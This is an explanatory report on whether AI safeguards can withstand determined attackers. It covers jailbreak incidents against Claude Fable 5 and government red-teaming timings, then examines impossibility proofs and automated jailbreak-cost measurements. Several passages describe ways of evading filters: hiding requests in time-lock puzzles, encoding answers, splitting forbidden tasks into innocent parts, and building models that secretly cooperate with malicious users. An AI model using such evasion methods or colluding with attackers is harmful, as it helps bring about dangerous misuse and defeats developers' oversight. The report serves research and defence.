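# Whether AI safeguards can stop a skilled and determined adversary

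## What does it mean to say that a determined person can always get past a safeguard?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain research papers and help a scientist plan a laboratory experiment. Some of these abilities would also help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. The companies that run these models therefore use safeguards (sometimes called "guardrails"), which are measures meant to prevent harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may have an account. Companies and governments also ask specialists to attack the safeguards to find weak points early, a practice called red-teaming.

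Red-teamers keep getting past AI safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two years of government testing in which the institute's staff found a bypass of the most serious kind for every system they tried. Anthropic, which makes Claude, concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full resistance is "probably impossible" for any AI model. There is little dispute that safeguards sometimes fail, but people disagree about what follows from that.

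The release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 shows how that disagreement goes. Anthropic said that it had never put stronger safeguards on a model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a tester who goes by the name Pliny the Liberator soon announced that the model was "liberated", and posted screenshots to support a claim to have drawn out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its refusals, and that the separate systems guarding the most dangerous subjects had held. Some of the answers, the company said, had not come from Fable 5 at all, and the others contained general information that anyone could find in public sources. Both accounts could be largely true. Pliny may well have got the model to say things it should have declined to say, without bringing anybody closer to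 a weapon. (Each side was also marking its own work.)

Within days, the US government issued an order in response to a different bypass reported by Amazon researchers, and the order led Anthropic to withdraw the model until July. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the order, which they thought could help America's adversaries.

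### The layers around a model

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model before release to decline dangerous requests. This layer is weak on its own. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that users can persuade nearly all large language models to continue after a refusal, and that this weakness is old.

Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests to the model and its answers, and block what looks harmful. They run separately from the model, so a user who has persuaded the model to comply still has to get the exchange past them. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

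It is hard to decide where to draw the line because much work in security and biology is dual use, meaning that the same task serves defenders and attackers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups for this reason. Fable 5's classifiers should always block work on ransomware. They should also block penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's systems with the client's consent, because the request looks the same with or without that consent. Scanning public systems for information counts as lower risk and often gets through. Requests to fix a known flaw should always get through, but some are blocked because Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary too wide. This "safety margin" catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

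Monitoring after the fact is slower. The company reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse, closes accounts and fixes the weakness that allowed the misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy the company admits hurts it with customers. Monitoring cannot take back an answer that a user has already read, but it can cut short a project that needs weeks of questions, and anyone who makes a clumsy attempt risks being caught.

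Account and access rules determine who can send requests to a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic also expects to keep blocking penetration testers' work until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it themselves. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove the model's refusals and switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot fix a copy it no longer hosts.

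### Jailbreaks, uplift and marginal risk

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks only unlock tasks within the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a field. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm rarely comes from a single answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in 2025, the UK institute's Davies contrasted a model's one-off toxic remark with universal jailbreaks, which help a user through harmful work that takes many exchanges. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that it expected more of the lesser kinds to be found.

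Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, the uplift would have been large. If the same jailbreak led to the same discovery today, the uplift would be zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

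Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what would exist without it. Uplift measures how much the model helps a person carry out an attack, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. For example, if a hypothetical model raises one person's chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%, that person's uplift is two percentage points. The marginal risk is greater if ten thousand people would try than if ten would, and greater if a successful attack would kill a great many people than if it would shut down a website. A model can therefore provide modest uplift and still add a lot of risk, or provide a lot of uplift and add little risk.

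### Three claims in one sentence

"A determined person can always get past a safeguard" can mean that some bypass exists. It can also mean that a particular person will find one without spending more time or money, or running a greater risk of detection, than they can accept. Or it can mean that the bypass will give that person enough help to cause harm. People switch between these meanings and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

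The easiest claim to support is that some bypass exists. The UK institute's record suggests this, and Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a proof that, as NIST explains it, every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that will defeat it. But Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) states that the proof gives attackers no method for finding new exploits.

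A combination lock also shows the difference between a way in existing and someone finding it. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, and one of them opens it. A thief who tries one every ten seconds, day and night, may need up to 116 days. How well the lock protects depends on how long the thief has and whether anyone interrupts. Jailbreaking is less orderly and in some ways easier, since failed attempts can give hints and other people publish what worked. It still takes effort, and the amount varies enormously. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes of expert time to develop a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. It expects that a novice would need far longer.

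A person who gets past a safeguard may gain little from it. The answer may be wrong, freely available elsewhere, or too technical for them to use. The UK institute warns that its measure, how often a model complies with forbidden requests, may not indicate risk, because it leaves out whether the information is accurate and whether a novice could follow it. But defenders should not count on a jailbreak making the answers worse. The forbidden information obtained with the institute's universal jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would have given. A person with such a jailbreak has, in effect, the unprotected model, and the harm they can do depends on how capable that model is and on their own skills and resources.

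Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about this last step. Nobody denied that Amazon's researchers had a working bypass. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. That argument is about uplift, so it would hold even if bypasses were common, but not if somebody used a similar bypass to reach an ability that only Fable 5 had.

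### Two kinds of skill

"Determined" describes how hard a person will try, but not what they are good at. They may be skilled in a harmful field, such as virology, chemistry or breaking into networks, without being skilled at defeating safeguards, or the reverse. For example, a trained biologist may be a beginner at jailbreaking, and a gifted jailbreaker may be unable to tell a sound laboratory protocol from a plausible wrong one.

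Anthropic makes this distinction in a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One score measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, and whether it speeds up experts in the field or helps only novices. A separate score measures how much effort and skill with language models a user needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak might produce expert-level work but take so much adjustment that few people could use it. A jailbreak also gets a lower rating when many of its outputs are useless and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker then has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

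Actors who might try to get past a safeguard fall into four types, though real cases will overlap. A novice has a basic technical education but no specialist training in the harmful field, and usually no jailbreaking skill unless they can borrow it from others. A lone expert knows the harmful field well but has only one person's time and money, and may never have tried to defeat a classifier. An organised group can recruit people with both skills and divide the work, but more people might then talk or attract attention. A state can employ both kinds of specialist for years and has little to fear from losing an account, though it may also have the least to gain if its own laboratories already have the knowledge the model could provide. "Skilled adversary" could describe any of these except the novice, and the same safeguard might delay a virologist for a month but a professional jailbreaker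 for only an afternoon.

### What computer security suggests

Computer security practitioners have worked with imperfect protection for decades, and they judge most defences by the burden each puts on an attacker. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides that burden into difficulty, expense and risk. A stolen password isn't enough to log in if the system also checks which device is being used. Defrauding an unemployment scheme on a large scale requires buying false identities and forging pay stubs, which may cost more than the fraud brings in. A burglar can easily break one window, but one who breaks windows every night will probably encounter the police.

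Some AI testers now measure safeguards in this way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ranks leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. According to Help Net Security, Vassilev also likens new jailbreaks to "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws known only to the person who finds them, and notes that finding and using these in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state.

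The comparison is imperfect for two reasons. First, software engineers can usually close a hole without making the program worse for everyone else. By contrast, the new classifier Anthropic trained against the Amazon technique blocked it more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Second, attackers' motives differ. Expense deters a fraudster who wants a profit. ARI's stated goal is a bar so high that only the most determined attackers persist, those willing to accept severe consequences. Where the danger is mass harm, these may be exactly the people to worry about.

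### Where people come down

AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that safeguards had made attacks by everyday users much less likely to succeed, but that determined attackers with deep technical expertise still got through. Attackers could also use open-weight models. Researchers had spent just $200 to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download. Some conclude that safeguards are futile against the attackers who matter, because guarding a dangerous ability in one model achieves little if another model offers it without safeguards. The article doesn't go that far, and holds that careful engineering can make models on a company's own servers meaningfully secure. The futility argument also depends on what freely available models can do, so it has much less force while the most dangerous abilities exist only in models that companies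 still control.

Others think that safeguards are worth having because they make misuse harder, even if they never stop everyone. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and common, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare. David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, points to real cases in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. Anthropic had reported several attempts at misuse in September 2026, and said it had detected and disrupted each of them. This is decent evidence that monitoring catches some people, but it doesn't show how many were missed, because a company can only report the misuse it notices.

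A third group regards safeguards as useful only in combination. Anthropic's statement on Fable 5, for example, describes a plan to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and use monitoring to shut down any that succeed. NTI's Stiefel extends the idea beyond the company to governance frameworks and security practices that have to develop along with the technology.

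## Has it been proved that every safeguard can be bypassed?

Taken literally, the claim that every safeguard can be bypassed is false. A filter that refuses every request is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt can defeat, though it makes the model behind it useless. A meaningful proof would have to show that any system that answers most of the harmless requests people send it can be bypassed.

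Researchers build this condition into their work in different ways. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, require a filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe what happens without this condition. A company could accept only pre-approved requests, give only pre-approved answers, and check in advance that every combination is harmless. The checking might be impractical, and the result would be a large lookup table that lacks most of what makes a language model useful. Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study a game in which an AI gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can read. They prove that giving advice that helps the defender involves a trade-off. This formalizes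 the dual-use problem and suggests that some conflict between safety and usefulness would remain however good the filter was.

### Vassilev's theorem

The best-known impossibility proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a NIST paper that *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. The proof adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns strings of text.

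Chaitin's version uses the complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost always have high complexity because no program does much better than listing them. Chaitin proved that, for any fixed method of checking proofs, there is some number n such that the method can never establish that any particular string has complexity above n, even though nearly all strings do.

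Suppose, for contradiction, that such proofs exist for every n. Then someone can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that some string has complexity above n, and then prints that string. The program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes few bits to write (about 30 if n is a billion). For a large enough n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits. But it would print a string that no program that short can print, so the search can never succeed.

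Vassilev applies this to the set of prompts that a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", which is infinite because anyone can make a bad prompt longer by adding harmless text. A checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. The theorem is that for every checker, there is some truth about the blocked prompts for which no proof makes the checker return 1. Vassilev proves this by running Chaitin's search over the blocked prompts, using the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt. Vassilev then concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

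That conclusion doesn't follow. The checker cannot verify that x is complicated, meaning that no short program prints it, but whether x is complicated doesn't affect whether a filter blocks it. The proof takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, and it doesn't use the model's answers.

The proof can't show that every safeguard can be bypassed, because it applies equally well to a filter that refuses everything. Such a filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so every step of the proof holds for it. The checker can't verify the complexity of some of these prompts, but the filter still blocks them all.

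Vassilev also mentions a more relevant statement, that x is a prompt the policy forbids. If the proof had produced a harmful prompt that no checker could prove harmful, it would have come closer to showing that every safeguard can be bypassed. But a filter can block every prompt it can't prove harmless, so the unprovable cases would become false positives instead of bypasses. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed, sound verifier has a level of complexity above which it can't certify cases that do comply with the policy. A cautious filter built on such a verifier would block some harmless requests, which may seriously reduce its usefulness.

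Real models only accept prompts up to a maximum length, called the context window, so Vassilev offers a second theorem for a finite number of prompts. It has the same gap and two more. With finitely many blocked prompts, short programs might print all of them, and then the statement about complexity is false for every prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker never returns 1. But the theorem was supposed to establish that the checker can't verify some true statement, and a checker that doesn't verify a false one is working correctly.

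The other new gap concerns the size of n. The proof works only if n can exceed the length of the search program, but with finite prompts, the statement can be true only up to a certain n. No prompt is much more complex than it is long, since a program can simply contain the text and print it. Suppose, for illustration, that a context window holds four million characters, or 32 million bits. Once n is much above 32 million, the statement is false for every prompt. But the search program has to contain the policy and the checker, and a classifier with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. Unless someone could compress that classifier about 500-fold, the search program would be longer than any n for which the statement can be true, and there would be no contradiction. The argument may still work for a small checker based on simple rules.

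Nobody seems to have published a critique of the proof as of early December 2026, so the objections above have no published reply. The proof is short enough for a patient reader to check the objections against it.

None of this shows that Vassilev's conclusion is false. The paper's informal argument, based on the ambiguity of language, is more persuasive than its theorem. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and the filter gets the same words from all three. The testing record is enough to justify Vassilev's practical advice, which NIST also gives, to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and plan to limit the damage when one succeeds.

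### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Ball and colleagues, who include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, have a much stronger result. They show how to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt so that a model with enough computing time can recover it but a faster, weaker filter can't. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. It locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation.

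A toy version uses the prime numbers 5 and 11, whose product is 55. Start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55. The results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, and the last number is the key to the message. Someone who knows only 55 has to do the squarings one after another. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring starts from the previous result.

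The puzzle-maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. A rule from number theory lets the puzzle-maker replace 1,024 with 24, its remainder after dividing by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Dividing 2²⁴ by 55 leaves a remainder of 16, the same key. The shortcut hardly matters with numbers this small, but with primes hundreds of digits long and a trillion squarings, the puzzle-maker needs a few thousand multiplications while everyone else needs the full trillion. Nobody has proved that solvers have no faster method, but cryptographers have looked for decades without finding one.

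The puzzle still has to look like an ordinary prompt. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. Ball and colleagues found a way to sample text so that anyone with the same model can recover the random choices from the words. An attacker can therefore replace the random choices with an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution decrypts it. Well-encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompt is as natural as any other the model might have written.

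Theorem 1 applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, there is a source of adversarial prompts that is about as fast as the innocent one, and a model that gives harmful answers to those prompts, such that no prompt filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. A filter can stop the adversarial prompts by blocking everything from both sources, but it then fails the usefulness condition because it blocks the innocent prompts too.

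Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one is about bypasses. It rests on several assumptions, which determine how far it applies to Claude or ChatGPT.

Ball and colleagues build a special model for their proof. They start with an ordinary model and add a routine that looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, solves it, and carries out the request inside. They prove that models like this can exist, and they admit that the behaviour is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical. That is a fair warning against complacency, but it isn't evidence that any current model has this weakness. An ordinary model doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles unless someone asks it to, and a filter could read that request.

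The assumption is more realistic when a company doesn't trust whoever built the model. Ball and colleagues prove two further theorems about a model that cooperates with malicious users, either by sharing a secret key with them or by publishing a public one. In both cases, no filter that runs in a feasible amount of time can catch the harmful prompts, even if it is more powerful than the model.

Theorem 1 also applies only to filters much weaker than the model. Formally, if the model needs time t, the theorem covers filters whose time grows more slowly than t raised to some fixed power below one. If that power were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that take well under a million. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and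 would also need some way to make the filter itself trustworthy. This reply is less persuasive for a company that is happy with its model and only wants a second copy to check requests. The company would have to pay for the extra computation, which is expensive but possible.

A third assumption is that the filter can't see the model's internal activity as it runs. Some classifiers do read this activity. Once the model in the theorem has solved the puzzle, the harmful request is somewhere in that activity, so a classifier that reads it doesn't have to do the squarings itself. The theorem therefore leaves open whether such classifiers can succeed. Glukhov and colleagues, who also leave them out of their analysis, suspect that guaranteeing reliable detection could be hard. Ball and colleagues conclude from their results that safety can't come only from filters outside the model, so the model's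 own judgement has to be part of it. That conclusion supports better training and looking inside the model, and doesn't suggest that safeguards are hopeless.

### Filters that read the answer

Theorem 1 covers only filters that read prompts. In its construction, the model gives its harmful answer in plain language, so a filter that reads answers might catch it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove Theorem 4, which covers filters that read answers. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. This holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model.

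The theorem is limited by how it defines harm. An "oracle", representing what would happen in the real world, determines how harmful each answer is, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. The construction hides the harm in the answer behind a time-lock puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve. As a realistic case, Ball and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a complicated business plan which cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful.

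This makes Theorem 4 less relevant to someone who wants help with a weapon. That person has to understand the answer to use it, so instructions hidden behind a puzzle that nobody can solve would not help them. A filter with the same knowledge as the attacker could in principle read anything the attacker can.

The exception is an answer in a code that the attacker knows and the filter doesn't. Glukhov and colleagues consider a model that will rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user specifies, and a filter that sees only the rewritten answer. Any permitted sentence, even one about the weather, could then be an encoded forbidden sentence, because some code turns one into the other. They prove that if the filter has to block forbidden content in every code a user might know, it must block every answer or none, and the usefulness condition rules out blocking every answer.

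This theorem also makes two assumptions that favor the attacker. The first is that the model can apply any code accurately. Glukhov and colleagues doubted that the models of 2023 could do this, although they expected tools for running programs to help. The second is that the filter doesn't see the request, which is where the user would explain the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a system that reads the request and the answer together. They think such a system would still struggle when a request contains a program, because Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine what every program will do. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem is about ideal computers with unlimited memory. A filter could also refuse any program it can't analyze, though this would make the model less useful to the many people who write software with it.

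### A filter with no bypass, if the judge is right

*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) gives a case in which a safeguard provably works. It starts with a judge, a program that decides whether an answer leaks protected material. A filter sends each of the model's answers to the judge. If the judge finds a leak, the user gets a fixed, safe reply, and otherwise the user gets the model's answer unchanged. No prompt can then get the user an answer that the judge counts as a leak, and every acceptable answer still gets through. This safeguard is useful and finite, and it cannot be bypassed provided that the judge is correct and nobody can tamper with the filter.

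Most of the difficulty is now in writing a correct judge. Feng and Stiller allow the judge to recognise paraphrases, translations and coded versions of the protected material, but only if its decoder can undo them. Leaks that no efficient decoder recognises are outside their analysis. The judge also can't tell whether an answer gives the user anything new, because it doesn't see where the content came from. A correct judge for a password is close to a simple text search, but there is no comparable test for help with a biological weapon. Whether a laboratory protocol would help someone depends on whether it works and on what that person already knows, so writing a correct judge is at least as much a problem in biology as in mathematics.

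The same filter appears in an earlier paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they describe as a work in progress, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) try to prove that some models can have no perfect jailbreak classifier. They suppose that the most powerful jailbreakable model has a perfect classifier, and argue that adding the classifier would produce an even better model, contradicting the assumption that the original was the best. But nobody could jailbreak the new model, so it isn't a better *jailbreakable* model, and there is no contradiction. They also assume, without proof, that a most powerful jailbreakable model exists. Their second claim is that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one. To illustrate this, they tried three Tamil jailbreaks on three models and asked each model to judge all nine outputs. The strongest model, GPT-4o,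 judged seven correctly, and the weakest, Llama 2, judged none correctly. A filter that can't read Tamil will plausibly misjudge it, but the filter could also block all Tamil text. Glukhov and colleagues also mention an older statistical theorem: if a model has any chance of misbehaving, some prompt makes it misbehave to an arbitrary degree. That theorem applies to a model without an external filter.

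A company with no perfect judge to build into its system may still want to know whether a bypass exists. Feng and Stiller prove that this is hard to determine in general, even when prompts have a maximum length and the definition of a leak is fixed. Once someone has found a leaking prompt, anyone can confirm it by running the model. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Certifying that there is no leaking prompt is co-NP-complete. Unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, some safe systems therefore have no short, quickly checkable proof of their safety.

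To prove this, Feng and Stiller construct an artificial model that leaks exactly when the prompt solves a given logic puzzle, so finding a leak is as hard as solving the puzzle. The result is therefore about the worst case, and a system that is hard to certify may still be safe. Feng and Stiller also find simplified versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, that a program can certify quickly, but adding one more layer that combines information from the whole prompt makes certification hard again.

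In one set of experiments, researchers trained two open-weight Qwen models to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. They then wrote 4,096 prompts for each secret and ran them all. Of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, 30 leaked the secret on at least one prompt and 18 on none. For those 18, the complete run proves that none of the 4,096 prompts bypasses the safeguard.

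This proof is narrow. In one of the 18 cases, the secret leaked when Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight, and a separate search with different prompts also recovered it. Testing only a random sample of the prompts proves even less. A tester who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of the combinations that did leak. If only one prompt leaks, the tester needs to try 3,892 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A company's report that its testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore evidence about how hard such jailbreaks are to find, but it can't show that none exist.

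### Harm from harmless answers

Even a filter that judges every answer perfectly would miss harm that comes only from combining answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who splits a forbidden task into parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation, and then puts the parts together. Each part has ordinary uses, so blocking it would also block everyone who wants it for those uses, while allowing it would help the user complete the forbidden task. A better filter can't avoid this trade-off as long as it checks only one exchange at a time, because the other parts and the plan that connects them are outside that exchange.

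The argument that a user can assemble a forbidden text from permitted parts only matters when the parts contain something the user doesn't know and the user knows how they fit together. Every forbidden text consists of letters, for example, and no useful system can ban the alphabet. But anyone who can ask for the right letters in the right order already has the text, so the model has given them no uplift. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the argument can require strong assumptions about the user, and that the danger has to be assessed case by case. It mainly applies to people with expertise in the harmful field, because a novice who doesn't know what the parts of a task are can't ask for them.

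Automation might reduce the need for that expertise. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) presents software that breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking smaller ones, puts them to a model and combines the answers. It also proposes measuring how much forbidden information a series of answers reveals in total, whereas most jailbreak tests check whether a single answer is acceptable. A system can limit that total by randomly returning empty replies, with a probability that depends on how much the answer could reveal. The paper proves that such limits trade off against usefulness. Some of the empty replies, for example, will go to people with harmless questions.

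Glukhov and colleagues also analyze the most extreme case, a system with only two permitted answers. If the model cooperates and nothing screens the instructions it receives, the system can still release any forbidden text over enough exchanges, because each answer carries one bit of information, like a dot or a dash in Morse code. Under those conditions, the only secure system is one that always gives the same answer, which is more or less a filter that refuses everything. Their argument is much weaker when a company monitors across conversations and accounts and can tell which exchanges belong together.

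### The results side by side

| Result | Main assumptions | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev: unlimited prompts | A fixed checker; infinitely many blocked prompts | Some blocked prompts are complex in a way that the checker can't verify | That any harmful prompt gets past a filter |
| Vassilev: finite context window | The same, with a maximum prompt length | At most the same, and only for checkers that are small compared with the longest prompt | That any harmful prompt gets past a filter |
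| Ball and colleagues: prompt filters (Theorem 1) | Time-lock puzzles exist; a specially built model; a much weaker filter with no view of the model's internals; innocent prompts get through | Some models have adversarial prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones | That current models are like this, or that equally powerful filters, output filters or classifiers reading internal activity must fail |
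| Ball and colleagues: output filters (Theorem 4) | Time-lock puzzles exist; neither the model nor the filter can check the harm | Some harmful answers look the same as safe ones to every efficient filter | That filters fail where a knowledgeable reader could recognise the harm |
| Glukhov and colleagues: coded answers | The model applies any code the user specifies; the filter sees only the answer | The filter must allow every answer or none | That a filter fails if it reads the request as well |
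| Glukhov and colleagues: combined answers | The user can split up the task and reassemble it; the rule covers one exchange at a time | Such a rule must either let the parts through or block harmless uses of them | That a novice could do this, or that monitoring many exchanges would fail |
| Feng and Stiller: certification | Worst-case models; prompts of limited length; a fixed judge | There is no quick general way to certify that a system never leaks, unless a widely held conjecture is wrong | That any particular system leaks |
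| Feng and Stiller: complete output filter | A correct judge; a filter that nobody can tamper with; a safe fallback reply | No prompt gets a leak past the filter, and acceptable answers are unaffected | That anyone can build a correct judge for subjects such as biological weapons |

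## How much skill, time and money does a bypass take in practice?

The skill, time and money needed for a bypass depend mostly on the model. In July 2026, an automated search costing a few hundred dollars could find a universal jailbreak for two leading models, while professionals who attacked Claude Fable 5 for days got only part of what they wanted. Testers usually report their effort as hours of expert work, dollars spent on computing, or the share of attempts that succeed. A model can seem easy to break by one of these measures and hard by another.

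### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute took ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours to jailbreak another, both in tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. For the first model, an expert found and used a publicly known weakness. For the second, the institute had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which then worked about as well as the old one. Most of the fortyfold gap therefore came from having to develop a new attack instead of finding an existing one. Anyone who obtained the new jailbreak before the developer fixed the weakness could use it without repeating that work.

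The institute credits the improvement to extra layers of safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks sooner. It saw much less progress outside biology. Some monitoring systems cover only one kind of misuse, so the same model can take far longer to jailbreak for biology than for other subjects. Some malicious requests get an answer without a jailbreak. More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public red-teaming contest, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer has put into the defences.

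Cybersecurity safeguards have held for similar lengths of time. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop. A configuration problem then kept UK AISI from checking whether OpenAI's fix worked. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

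The institute also broke the safeguards on the next model, GPT-5.6. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, and they kept working through long agentic tasks such as developing software exploits. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. These results are in OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model), which the security firm Penligent summarises.

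People who attack safeguards for a living worked all of these hours, so the figures are a better guide to how long an organised group would need than to how long a lone biology expert would need.

### Dollars of automated search

The toolkit behind FAR.AI's leaderboard removes much of the need for human skill in an attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built it from 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of which they adapted from public sources. The techniques combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, had one experienced red-teamer design another 500 from the same techniques, and tried all 1,500 on each of four leading models.

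The attacks had to get a model to answer harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each field had 72 requests. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers began with eight requests per field and dropped any attack that failed on more than four of them. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and ran those that succeeded on at least half of these on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

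An automated grader checked whether each answer was detailed and relevant and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Timm and colleagues compared its results with human judgements of 600 answers. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the leaderboard probably understates the number of working jailbreaks. Neither the grader nor the human reviewers checked whether the answers were scientifically correct.

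| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (biology: over $14,200) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (biology: over $14,200) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |
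| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |

Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model and mostly left out techniques that rarely work. The same experience and techniques achieved nothing against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

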